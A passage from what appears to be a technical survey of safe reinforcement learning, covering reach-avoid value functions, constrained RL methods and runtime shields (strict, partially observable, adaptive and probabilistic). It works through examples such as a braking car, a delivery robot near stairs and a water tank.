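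Solanki and colleagues replace the minimum with a sum over a fixed period. The running cost is zero outside the unsafe set and negative inside it, so the total is negative exactly when the run enters the set. Discounting changes the size of the total but not its sign. They prove that the resulting set is exact and that learning updates with small steps converge to the correct function. However, every safe state has the value 0, whether the car is 1 metre or 100 metres from the unsafe set, so a small error in a learned value can make a safe state count as unsafe.

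### Adding a target

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the discounted value to reach-avoid problems. They add a second margin for the target, written here as ℓ_T(s) and positive inside the target set. At each time t, a run's score is the smaller of the target margin at t and the lowest safety margin up to t. The run counts at its best t, and the value is the best score that any policy achieves. With signs flipped to match the margin above, the Bellman equation and its discounted version are:

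V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max{ ℓ_T(s), maxₐ V(s′) } }

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ ℓ(s), ℓ_T(s) } + γ min{ ℓ(s), max{ ℓ_T(s), maxₐ V(s′) } }

This time the discount makes the value more cautious, because a run that ends early succeeds only if it is already in the target, so the extra term can only lower the value. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted update is a contraction, and that tabular Q-learning converges on a finite grid if it keeps trying every action in every state. The states with a positive discounted value always form a subset of the true reach-avoid set. This subset grows with γ and, under mild conditions, approaches the true set as γ goes to 1.

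Suppose the car's target is the last 15 metres before the wall. From 40 metres away at 20 metres per second, the driver can brake and stop 10 metres from the wall, so the undiscounted value is 5. The discounted value is 1.1 with γ = 0.9 and −2.6 with γ = 0.8, and the negative value wrongly classifies the state as one from which the car cannot succeed. With either discount, the best first action is to hold the speed, because the car then reaches the target sooner. The car hits the wall afterwards, but this doesn't count as a failure because a reach-avoid specification ends when the car reaches the target. A designer who wants the car to stop has to include standing still in the target.

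A different discount avoids the false rejections. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, use one that multiplies only the future value:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max{ ℓ_T(s), γ maxₐ V(s′) } }

Multiplying a value by a positive number never changes its sign, so the set of states with positive value is exact for every γ above 0. For the car at 40 metres and γ = 0.8, this value is 3.2.

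The guarantee by Hsu and colleagues rules out false successes, which are states where the predicted outcome is success but the solution's own policy fails. It holds for exact solutions. In their experiments with neural networks, the false-success rate was 6.6% or 7.9% for a simple steered car, depending on how sharply it could turn, 20% for a simulated lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. The guarantee therefore gives little assurance about a trained network.

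Hsu and colleagues' remedy is to use the network only to choose actions. Before the machine acts, a simulator plays the learned policy forward and checks whether it succeeds. With an accurate simulator, the false-success rate is zero by construction. In the pursuit game, though, the check depends on how well the simulated opponent plays. Hsu and colleagues tried thousands of scripted defences from starting points where the attacker had won in simulation, and in 33% of cases at least one defence stopped the attacker.

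Another experiment compared the reach-avoid value with the usual sum of rewards and penalties. A point moving upwards had to steer around obstacles into a target. The sum worked well with a penalty of 1 for hitting an obstacle, but learning was much slower with a penalty of 0.1. In a second layout with two thin obstacles, the policies trained on sums failed in the region below the obstacles, even when a collision ended the episode. The reach-avoid policy succeeded almost everywhere that success was possible and had no penalty to tune.

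### Pursuing reward where it is safe

An agent that only maximises a safety value learns the safest behaviour, which is rarely the most useful. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), or RCRL, instead uses the value as a constraint on an agent that also earns rewards. The feasible set contains the states from which some policy can keep the margin at or above 0 forever. Within this set, the agent maximises reward subject to staying safe. Outside it, the agent minimises its worst future violation.

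During training, a second network sets a penalty weight for each state. This weight should become small inside the feasible set and large outside it. The paper proves convergence under mild assumptions, but the guarantee applies only to the trained agent. While training, the agent has to cross the boundary of the feasible set to learn where the boundary is, and in the experiments this led to more violations early on.

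Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify a weakness in how RCRL handles recovery. If a lorry is 20 km/h over the speed limit, its worst violation is already 20, so a policy that minimises the worst violation can leave it 20 over forever and score no worse than if it slowed down. This objective also gives a weak learning signal, because an improvement changes the value only if it changes the worst moment.

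The RESPO method minimises the discounted sum of violations outside the feasible set, so every second of speeding, for example, adds to the total. In deterministic systems, if the agent can return to the feasible set and the discount factor is close enough to 1, the best policy provably does so with the lowest possible total violation.

RCRL also assumes that both the system and the policy are deterministic. For random systems, RESPO learns the probability φ(s) that a run from s ever violates the constraint:

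φ(s) = max{ 1 if s is a violation and 0 otherwise, average of φ(s′) }

RESPO then weights the two objectives by this probability under the safest policy, so recovery matters more where even the safest policy is likely to fail. The equation for φ has the same defect as the earlier ones, because φ = 1 everywhere always solves it.

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) keeps the division into two regions but uses a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action. When a drone can pass a pillar on the left or the right, such a policy can produce either action, whereas a policy that averages the two flies into the pillar. The method trains the policy to favour high-reward actions among those with a non-negative safety value in feasible states, and actions with a smaller worst violation in other states.

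If the learned safety value is wrong, the agent can take the reward-seeking branch in a doomed state. Li and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the error is at most ε and the agent requires a safety value of at least ε instead of 0, but they keep the threshold at 0 in their experiments. They note that it is hard to know when the error stays within such a bound, and describe learning an accurate safety value during training as an open problem.

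### Reaching the target at the lowest cost

Many policies may reach the target safely, but they can differ greatly in the energy or time they use. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) studies how to find the lowest-cost one in a deterministic system. The method adds two items to the state: a flag that records whether the run has ever entered the forbidden set, and the budget that remains after all costs so far. The run succeeds if it reaches the target without having entered the forbidden set and with a remaining budget of at least 0.

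This turns three requirements into a single problem of reaching an enlarged target. If a robot succeeds with an initial budget of 12 but not with 11.9, the lowest cost of any safe route is between 11.9 and 12. The algorithm, RC-PPO, learns a policy and value function for a range of initial budgets, then searches by bisection for the smallest budget whose value indicates success.

In simulation, RC-PPO reached the target about as often as the best alternatives, at up to 57% lower cost. In a wind field, a quadrotor controlled by RC-PPO first moved downwind, and it arrived sooner and with less energy than under the other methods. To check whether poorly chosen penalty weights explained the alternatives' results, So and colleagues ran a large grid search. RC-PPO beat every combination of weights, and they proved in a small example that no choice of weights gives the best solution.

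With the enlarged target, two policies that both miss the target can receive the same value even if only one of them enters the forbidden set. An agent that cannot complete its task therefore gets no reliable guidance on how to fail safely.

### Putting errors on the safe side

Marking a dangerous state as safe can cause a crash, which is worse than the performance lost by marking a safe state as dangerous. Tabbara and colleagues rule out the first error by computing guaranteed bounds on the value. They divide the state space into cells and, for each cell and action, calculate a region that contains every possible next state. Value iteration over these regions gives a lower bound on the true value and, if there are finitely many actions, an upper bound. With their discount, both reach-avoid bounds are valid no matter when the computation stops. The program then splits only the cells that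 the bounds do not classify. The method needs a known model with limits on how fast it can change, and they tested it in up to five dimensions.

In higher dimensions, Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, train a network W to satisfy two inequalities instead of the Bellman equation. In discrete time they amount to:

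W(s) ≤ ℓ(s), and W(s) ≤ maxₐ W(s′) wherever W(s) ≥ 0

From any state where W is at least 0, some action leads to a state where W is no lower. Repeatedly choosing such actions keeps the margin non-negative for the whole run, because the margin is never below W. Any function that satisfies both inequalities therefore marks only safe states as safe. Training maximizes W and penalizes violations of the second inequality. The network's structure enforces the first, up to a small smoothing error.

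The usual approach is to train on the equation itself, which tends to overestimate safety. Jang and Xiao prove that a function which satisfies the continuous-time equation everywhere except at its kinks lies on or above the true value. They also use the fact that if the robot moves at most at speed v and designers cap the margin at δ, an obstacle farther away than vτ + δ cannot affect the value over the next τ seconds. The network therefore needs only the nearby obstacles as input, and a new layout requires no retraining.

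The tests used a simulated steered car in nine kinds of layout, with at most six obstacles in range. Within the accuracy of the reference solution, the network classified no dangerous state as safe, and it had no collisions. It correctly classified between 96.7% and 99.9% of the safe states. Each of six competing methods classified some dangerous states as safe or had collisions, and the worst collided in up to 14.6% of runs. The new method failed in some scenes that were more crowded, where it has to merge obstacles into larger ones.

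For a quadrotor with ten state variables, between 0.004% and 0.16% of runs from states judged safe ended in a collision. For networks trained separately for each scene, the rate was between 0.10% and 13.2%. With dense obstacles, the conservative network recognised only 79% of a reference set of safe states. Training encourages the second inequality but does not enforce it, so these measured error rates are not guarantees. The method handles only avoidance, because a distant target would lie outside the local window.

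### What happens when chance enters

A worst-case value ignores how likely the worst outcome is, as the delivery robot shows. Suppose the margin is 2 metres at the dock, 1 in the corridor, 3 at the target and −1 at the foot of the stairs. If the worst possible outcome is assumed at every random step, the shortcut and the detour followed by "proceed" both have a value of −1. The shortcut has a 10% risk of a fall and the detour 2%, but even a risk of one in a billion would give −1. Waiting at the dock has a value of 2, so it is again the safest choice.

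Averaging the worst margin over runs does not solve the problem, because the average mixes distance with probability. The shortcut scores 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 and the detour scores 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 = 0.96. Both scores are positive although both routes can end in a fall, and the riskier shortcut scores higher because it avoids the narrow corridor. If the margin is instead −1 in the forbidden set and 0 everywhere else, the averages become −0.1 and −0.02, which are the negatives of the failure probabilities. This is why RESPO learns φ for random systems.

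Supporters of the worst-case reading can reply that many physical disturbances have limits. Wind, friction and measurement errors usually stay within a range that engineers can estimate, and the Bellman equation can include the worst disturbance w in that range:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ min over w of V(s′) }

If a wet road can reduce the car's braking from 5 to 2.5 metres per second each second, the worst-case stopping distance at 20 metres per second rises from 30 to 70 metres. A driver can use the 70-metre figure without knowing how often the road is wet. But if the brakes can also fail completely, however rarely, no distance guarantees that the car will stop in time.

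*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) reports a test of the bounded approach on a physical quadrotor learning to fly. The framework combines worst-case analysis with probabilistic analysis. A controller based on the worst-case analysis supervised the quadrotor and intervened only when safety required it or when new observations reduced confidence in the model. The quadrotor learned without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass. It also retreated from a strong disturbance that the experimenters introduced in flight.

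The designer has to choose a bound on disturbances, and a wider bound makes the machine more cautious. Even if gusts rarely exceed the bound, a long enough flight will probably meet one that does, as with the patrolling robots and their small risk per step. The worst-case guarantee does not cover that flight.

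## Shields that rule out every risk of failure

A worst-case safety value also determines which actions are acceptable in a state, namely those that keep the value at least 0 whatever disturbance occurs. A shield restricts the agent to these actions while it runs. The shields in this section aim to rule out every possible failure, which is the strictest meaning of "safe". Their designers need to know which transitions can happen. Only shields with a probability threshold also require the probabilities of those transitions.

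### From circuits to learning agents

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed shields for digital circuits too complex to verify in full. Their example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and corrects a forbidden output in the same time step.

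A component that kept both lights red forever would also satisfy these properties. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require minimum interference. The shield may change an output only when a violation would otherwise become unavoidable in the worst case, and it must change as little as possible. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller gives green to both roads. The shield can turn both lights red or only the highway's light. It has no way to determine which output the controller should have given, so it tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. It may deviate from the controller for at most k steps after an error. If a second error occurs within that period, the shield still enforces the properties but no longer limits how far it deviates from the controller. For the traffic light, the program found a shield with k = 1 in a fraction of a second, and the simplified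 circuit had 41 logic gates and five memory elements.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to learning agents. Such an agent can make a crash unavoidable long before it happens, so its shield also needs some information about how the environment responds to actions.

### How to construct a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and to limit wear the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn to keep the heater's energy use low, but how that use depends on the water level is unknown.

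1. **Specification.** A program translates the temporal logic formula into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads observations and actions one by one and enters an error state as soon as they violate the formula. For the tank, it has to remember how long ago the valve last switched.
2. **Abstraction.** The designer describes the environment with a second automaton. It must accept every sequence of observations and actions that the real environment can produce, and it may accept others as well. This makes it conservative.
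3. **Game.** The program pairs the states of the two automata and treats the result as a game. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses any observation that the abstraction permits, and the agent loses if the specification reaches its error state. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. **Winning region.** The program works backwards from the losing states. It marks a state as dangerous if, for every action, the environment has some response that leads to a state already marked. When it finds no more such states, the unmarked ones form the winning region, from which the agent can avoid losing forever.
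5. **Allowed actions.** In each winning state, the shield allows exactly those actions that lead to another winning state whatever the environment does.

The tank's shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nobody draws water. As with the car's braking distance, the shield has to act well before the failure. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the backward search takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

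*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) extends shield specifications to limits on discrete derivatives, such as how much a quantity may change from one step to the next. It leaves open how a shield that works in discrete steps affects the machine's continuous motion.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A pre-shield gives the agent the list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is not allowed. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield easy to add. A post-shield works with any agent, including one already trained without the shield.

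However, replacing actions can confuse a learner. If the robot proposes the shortcut and the shield makes it wait, the reward that follows results from waiting. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action that the agent carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues also considered either punishing the rejected proposal or giving it the same reward as its replacement. With the second option, the agent never learns to avoid dangerous proposals. Even with punishment, the trained policy may still propose dangerous actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first one it allows.

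### What the shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties. The first is correctness, which means that as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction permits, no run violates the specification and the agent always has at least one allowed action. This holds from the first step of training, however poor the policy is.

The second is minimum interference. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction and the observations so far, the action would leave a positive probability of a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The real environment may be more benign, so a shield with a coarse abstraction can block harmless actions.

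A shield and its environment together form another MDP, so any learning algorithm that provably converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, under two conditions. The agent must observe the shield's internal state as well as the environment's because the shield's decisions can depend on past events. For example, whether a valve may close can depend on when it opened. A post-shield must also choose replacement actions by a rule that stays fixed over time, although the rule may be random. The agent then learns the best policy that the shield permits, which may earn less reward than the best policy without a shield. Agents based on deep neural networks generally have no convergence proof even without a shield, so whether they converge with one has to be tested by experiment.

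### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues compared agents with and without shields on five tasks:

| Task | What the shield prevents | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | hitting walls, staying on a bomb for more than two steps | faster |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | hitting walls or a moving opponent | faster, with a better route in one variant |
| Simulated car circling a block | hitting walls | faster |
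| Submarine in the Atari game Seaquest | running out of oxygen, surfacing early without divers | none |
| Water tank | overflow, running dry, switching the valve too often | same optimal policy, reached sooner |

No shielded agent violated its specification, whereas the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training. Each shield for the grids, the car and the tank took at most two seconds to compute.

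On the larger grid, the robot had to visit two regions in order while an opponent circled the centre. Only the agent that submitted three ranked actions per step and received no punishment for corrected ones found the best route. The others settled on worse routes. Punishment probably hurt because it teaches the robot to avoid places where the shield often intervenes, even if the best route passes through them. On the smaller grid, however, an agent with three ranked actions and punishments reached the maximum reward, while an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions did not.

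The grid worlds were favourable tests because the abstraction matched the environment exactly. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result for a delivery drone that has to avoid a second drone. The model assumes that the second drone tries to collide, so the shield's guarantee covers anything that drone might do. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never crashed, and it reached a reward similar to the unshielded agent's in a fraction of the time. But a restrictive shield can slow learning, according to the article, because an agent may learn something useful from unsafe states.

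### A safe robot that never arrives

In the delivery robot's problem, the backward search leaves both the dock and the corridor in the winning region. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the minimal hitting probability at 0. At the dock, these are the detour and waiting, and in the corridor, the only one is "return".

The robot then satisfies "always avoid the stairs" but, as before, never delivers anything. If a door locked behind the robot in the corridor and it could not return, the search would mark the corridor as dangerous too, and the shield would block the detour.

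A reach-avoid shield has a stronger specification, which requires the robot to reach the target with probability 1 and enter the forbidden set with probability 0. In this example, no policy does both, so no such shield exists. An avoidance shield can make this problem hard to notice because it always leaves the robot a safe action.

Suppose builders add a ramp from the corridor to the target. The ramp is free of risk, but half the time the robot rolls back to the dock. A reach-avoid shield now exists. At the dock, it allows the robot to wait or take the detour, and in the corridor, it allows the robot to take the ramp or return. It would also block the robot from entering a storeroom it could never leave, whereas an avoidance shield would allow the robot to enter.

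Even this shield doesn't guarantee that the robot arrives, because it still allows waiting forever. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that the policy must be fair, meaning that in any state it visits infinitely often, it also takes every allowed action infinitely often. Every fair policy that obeys the shield reaches the target with probability 1. For example, a robot that picks uniformly among the allowed actions arrives after 12 steps on average. An endless run of bad luck on the ramp remains possible but has probability 0. This is called "almost-sure" arrival, whereas sure arrival would exclude even that run. Carr and colleagues take their method for computing shields from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), which makes this distinction.

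### Shields for agents that cannot see everything

Carr and colleagues study agents that don't know exactly which state they are in. The standard model for this is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which several states can give the agent the same observation. For example, a robot that cannot tell which of two corridors it has entered must choose an action that is acceptable in both.

The shield keeps a belief support, the set of all states that the agent could be in given its past actions and observations. After each step, it collects the states that could follow from any member of the set and discards those that don't fit the new observation. An action is allowed if every belief support that could result is winning. The shield doesn't need probabilities for any of this. For avoidance, the model only has to contain every transition that can really happen, because extra transitions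 just make the shield more restrictive. For reach-avoid specifications, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, since a route to the target that exists only in the model could lead the shield to allow an action that ends in a dead end.

They tested the method on six simulated grid tasks, which included reaching a goal with limited fuel and evading another robot. The main results are for REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning algorithm, trained for 5,000 episodes. An episode can contain at most one violation, and the counts are averages over the six tasks:

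| Training condition | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

An agent can therefore learn much of the caution that the shield enforces, especially if the shield is active most of the time but the agent occasionally experiences the consequences of a bad action. The agent still commits some violations, so this approach is unsuitable where a single failure is unacceptable. Carr and colleagues suggest it when the shield is overly cautious or when the forbidden states are unfortunate rather than critical. Giving the agent the belief support as an extra input, without a shield, sped up learning less than shielding did and did not prevent violations.

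Shielding also helped the agents find rewards. In one obstacle course, an unshielded agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. The benefit was small in the evasion task, where random actions led to the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. The shield in that task mostly blocked collisions that were already very unlikely.

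The number of belief supports limits the method, since a model with 20 states has more than a million possible supports. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split the environment into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and compute a shield for each. Each part includes the neighbouring states that the agent could enter from it, so that the shields can cover moves between parts. They report safe agents in environments a hundred times larger than those other model-based methods could handle.

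### A guarantee about the model

Shields guarantee safety only in the model, which is the main objection to them. In the game by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins automatically if the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, so the guarantee no longer holds after that point. Suppose the delivery robot's designer overlooked a 0.001 chance of the robot slipping down the stairs on the way back from the corridor. The shield would still allow "return", and a robot that kept walking back and forth would eventually fall with probability 1.

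*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shield cannot protect against a danger missing from its model, or ensure that a camera system recognises an object correctly. It argues, however, that the model can leave out everything irrelevant to safety. The drone's shield needs the positions of buildings but not the temperature or the delivery address. The tank's shield does not model energy use, which the agent has to learn, and the simulated car's shield needs only the sides on which a wall is within 60 pixels. A usable shield can therefore exist even when the full problem is far too complex to model. Alshiekh and colleagues add that some prior knowledge is necessary, because an agent without any can discover which actions are dangerous only by trying them.

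This reply is a better answer to the objection that good models take too much work than to the objection that they may be wrong. A small model is easier to check, but it still has to include every dangerous transition. Shields with a learned model replace the designer's knowledge with data and usually lose the absolute guarantee.

### Specifications that change at run time

A classical shield is built for one specification and one abstraction. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) relaxes the restriction to one abstraction. The shield tightens its bounds on unknown quantities as observations arrive, while the safety condition stays fixed. In other applications the safety condition also changes, for example when a robot discovers obstacles as it moves.

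Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, consider a robot that sees only a small square around itself. They divide the square into cells, each of which may contain an obstacle. With 400 cells there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible layouts, too many to prepare a shield for each. So they compute one shield per cell in advance and, at run time, combine the shields for the cells that are blocked.

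The combined shield allows an action only if all the separate shields allow it. This can leave no allowed action, for example when the shield for an obstacle on the left allows only a right turn and the shield for an obstacle on the right allows only a left turn. The algorithm removes such states, then the actions that could lead to them, and repeats until every remaining state has an allowed action. This is the same backward search as before, run on a graph from which the separate shields have already removed most transitions.

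A new obstacle may also come into view too late for the robot to avoid it. Corsi and colleagues prevent this by treating everything outside the visible square as an obstacle, so the robot always has a way to stay safe within the area it has seen. If the shield for the next view has no solution from the robot's position, the robot keeps using the old shield. They prove that this keeps the robot safe and always leaves it an allowed action, provided that the obstacles don't move.

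Preparing the shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the grid. On 70 random navigation problems, adapting them was almost always faster than computing a new shield at every step, and up to five times faster. Each adaptation took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average. The simulated robot makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so the slower adaptations would come too late on a real robot with that timing. The robot also sometimes stayed safe but got stuck before reaching its goal, which is a known problem.

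*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a post-shield that pushes a trained policy towards its targets by shifting the policy's action probabilities towards actions that make progress. An operator can adjust the strength of the shift, for example by raising it when the battery is low. In a simulated factory, users could add walls and new targets while the robot was moving. Anand and colleagues prove that a weak enough shift makes the loss of expected reward arbitrarily small, provided that the robot can get from any winning state to any other.

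In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) change the specification when the environment breaks an assumption. In one example, a mine pump must run after high water to prevent flooding and stay off after methane to prevent an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the requirements contradict each other and an ordinary shield has no valid action.

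When an assumption is violated, their system pauses the agent and weakens the assumption just enough to fit what happened. If no shield can then meet all the requirements, it also weakens a requirement and computes a new shield. For the mine, the new rule is to pump after high water unless there is methane. Over ten training runs, agents with a fixed shield for both original requirements complied in training but in none of the test episodes where the assumption failed. With repair, the agents complied in all of those episodes and earned slightly less reward (−765 against −747). In a version of Seaquest where oxygen suddenly ran out twice as fast, fixed shields also failed in nearly every episode, while the repaired shield kept the submarine supplied throughout.

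These success rates measure compliance with the repaired specification. In the mine, that specification no longer requires pumping while methane is present, so the water can keep rising until the methane clears.

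## Shields that allow a bounded probability of harm

Every route to the target carries some risk of a fall, so a strict shield, which blocks every risky action, prevents the delivery robot from reaching it. If the owner accepts a fall probability of 0.05, the shield must allow some risky actions while keeping the total probability of a fall within 0.05. Such a shield is much harder to build than a strict one.

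### Comparing an action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed the threshold shield, or δ-shield. It scores an action by the probability of entering the forbidden set if the agent takes that action now and then behaves as safely as possible:

Q_min(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V_min(s′)

V_min is the minimal hitting probability, so V_min(s) is the score of the safest action in state s. The shield allows action a if

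δ · Q_min(s, a) ≤ V_min(s)

With δ = 0.5, the agent may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 it may take only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. Because the threshold is relative, the agent always has at least one allowed action, even when every action is dangerous. An operator can change δ while the agent runs, since the risk scores don't depend on it. Jansen and colleagues lower δ when the agent stops making progress and restore it once progress resumes.

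This kind of shield needs the transition probabilities, unlike a strict shield. Jansen and colleagues estimated how other agents move by counting their moves in small arenas. The counts depend only on the controlled agent's rough position, such as near or far, north or south, so they also apply to larger arenas. Leaving rewards out of the model cut the number of states in one Pac-Man maze from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². This was still too many to analyse at once, so they looked only ten steps ahead, analysed states separately and treated the ghosts as independent of each other.

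With the shield, simple Q-learning agents did much better over 300 training episodes. In a small maze, the share of episodes won rose from 4% to 84% with one ghost and from 4% to 40% with two. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the average score rose from −129 to 340, but the player never won with or without the shield. The shield looked ten steps ahead, which was too few to keep the ghosts from encircling the player. In a simulated warehouse, a shield at just the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) describes the gain as an orders-of-magnitude reduction in training episodes.

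The scores for the largest maze took more than five hours to compute on one processor core. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) computes them at run time instead. A robot driving down a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the end, so the program uses the driving time to analyse the actions available there. Other agents move in the meantime, so the analysis has to cover every position they might have reached. Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of Snake. They kept the relative threshold, so computing the scores at run time does not change what they guarantee.

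### Small risks that add up

The threshold shield is useless for the delivery robot. V_min is 0 at the dock and in the corridor, so the condition is δ × 0.1 ≤ 0 for the shortcut and δ × 0.02 ≤ 0 for "proceed". Both fail for every δ above 0, so the robot never delivers. At δ = 0, the shield allows every action. An additive version applies the threshold to the difference between an action's score and V_min, rather than to their ratio. With an additive threshold of 0.02, the robot may proceed from the corridor but may not take the shortcut.

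Where even the safest action carries some risk, the shield can be far too lenient. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues give an example with three stages. At the first two, the agent can move on safely or take a gamble that fails with probability 0.1, and at the third it must take such a gamble. The safest policy therefore fails with probability 0.1. Taking one optional gamble and then acting carefully raises this to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. With δ = 0.5 the shield allows the optional gamble, because 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095 is below the safest policy's 0.1.

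The shield makes the same calculation at both optional stages and allows both gambles. An agent that takes them survives all three stages with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and fails with probability 0.271. Adding more optional stages would not change any individual comparison, so with 19 optional stages before the final gamble, the shield would still allow every gamble. An agent that took them all would fail with probability 0.88.

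The shield scores each action as if the agent will be as careful as possible from the next step on, and it never checks whether the agent was. Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely. They considered scoring each action by its worst possible continuation and comparing the result with a fixed limit. This would give a guarantee, but it could leave the agent with no allowed action.

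A fixed limit on the original scores doesn't solve the problem either. In the three-stage example, a limit of 0.2 allows both optional gambles, since each scores 0.19, and the total risk is again 0.271. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield of this type, which allows an action if some continuation keeps the risk over a set number of steps below a limit. To keep the computation manageable, the shield leaves out the risk the agent has already taken. According to the paper, the agent may therefore reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds.

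### Why no shield can have both guarantees

Heck and colleagues restate the strict shield's two guarantees, correctness and minimum interference, for a limit ν on the probability of failure:

- Strong safety: whatever policy the agent follows, it enters the forbidden set with probability at most ν once the shield is in place.
- Strong permissiveness: if the agent's own policy already keeps this probability at or below ν, the shield never changes its choices.

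For ν = 0, the strict shield has both properties. Heck and colleagues prove that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP without loops in which no shield has both.

To see why, take ν = 0.5 and a robot that starts in a hall. One of two doors opens, each with probability 0.5, and the robot enters the left or the right corridor. In either corridor it can walk, which always leads to the target, or jump, which always ends at the foot of the stairs.

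| Policy | Probability of a fall | Within the limit of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Walk in both corridors | 0 | yes |
| Jump only in the left corridor | 0.5 | yes |
| Jump only in the right corridor | 0.5 | yes |
| Jump in both corridors | 1 | no |

Consider the robot that jumps in both corridors, and suppose the left door has opened. The shield's inputs are the run so far and the proposal to jump. It can respond in two ways:

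1. It changes the proposal. Then it also changes the proposal of a robot that jumps only on the left, because the run and the proposal are identical. That robot was within the limit, so the shield isn't strongly permissive.
2. It lets the jump through. To keep the total at or below 0.5, it then has to change the jump in the right corridor. But there it also interferes with a robot that jumps only on the right, which was within the limit too.

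More memory or computing power would not help the shield. In the definition that Heck and colleagues use, it already has the complete history of the run, including the probabilities the agent gave to each action, but it has no information about what the robot would have done behind the other door. The limit applies to an average over both corridors, and each run passes through only one. A limit of 0 avoids this difficulty because a jump in either corridor violates it, whatever the robot does in the other.

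Changing the probabilities extends the proof to other limits. For ν = 0.05, the first step leads to each corridor with probability 0.025, straight to the stairs with probability 0.025, and straight to the target otherwise. The robot then falls with probability 0.05 if it jumps in one corridor and 0.075 if it jumps in both, so the same argument applies.

Some MDPs do not have this problem. If even the riskiest policy stays within the limit, a shield that does nothing has both properties. The theorem also depends on what information the shield receives. A program that could inspect the robot's entire policy could calculate the total risk across both corridors and interfere only when it exceeded the limit. Shields usually have no such access, and one of their main attractions is that they work with any agent.

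### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield without this information has to assume some behaviour for the runs that did not happen. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest behaviour in all of them, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes the most dangerous.

The optimistic shield keeps a tally called the incurred risk:

incurred risk = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) [ Q_min(sₖ, dₖ) − V_min(sₖ) ]

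Here hₖ is the run up to step k, sₖ is the state it reaches, and Pr(hₖ) is the probability of that run given the choices made in it. The agent's choice dₖ is a probability distribution over actions, and Q_min(sₖ, dₖ) averages the scores of those actions. The bracketed term is therefore how much more risk the choice adds than the safest choice would. The shield allows a choice if the tally, including that choice, is at most ν − V_min(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

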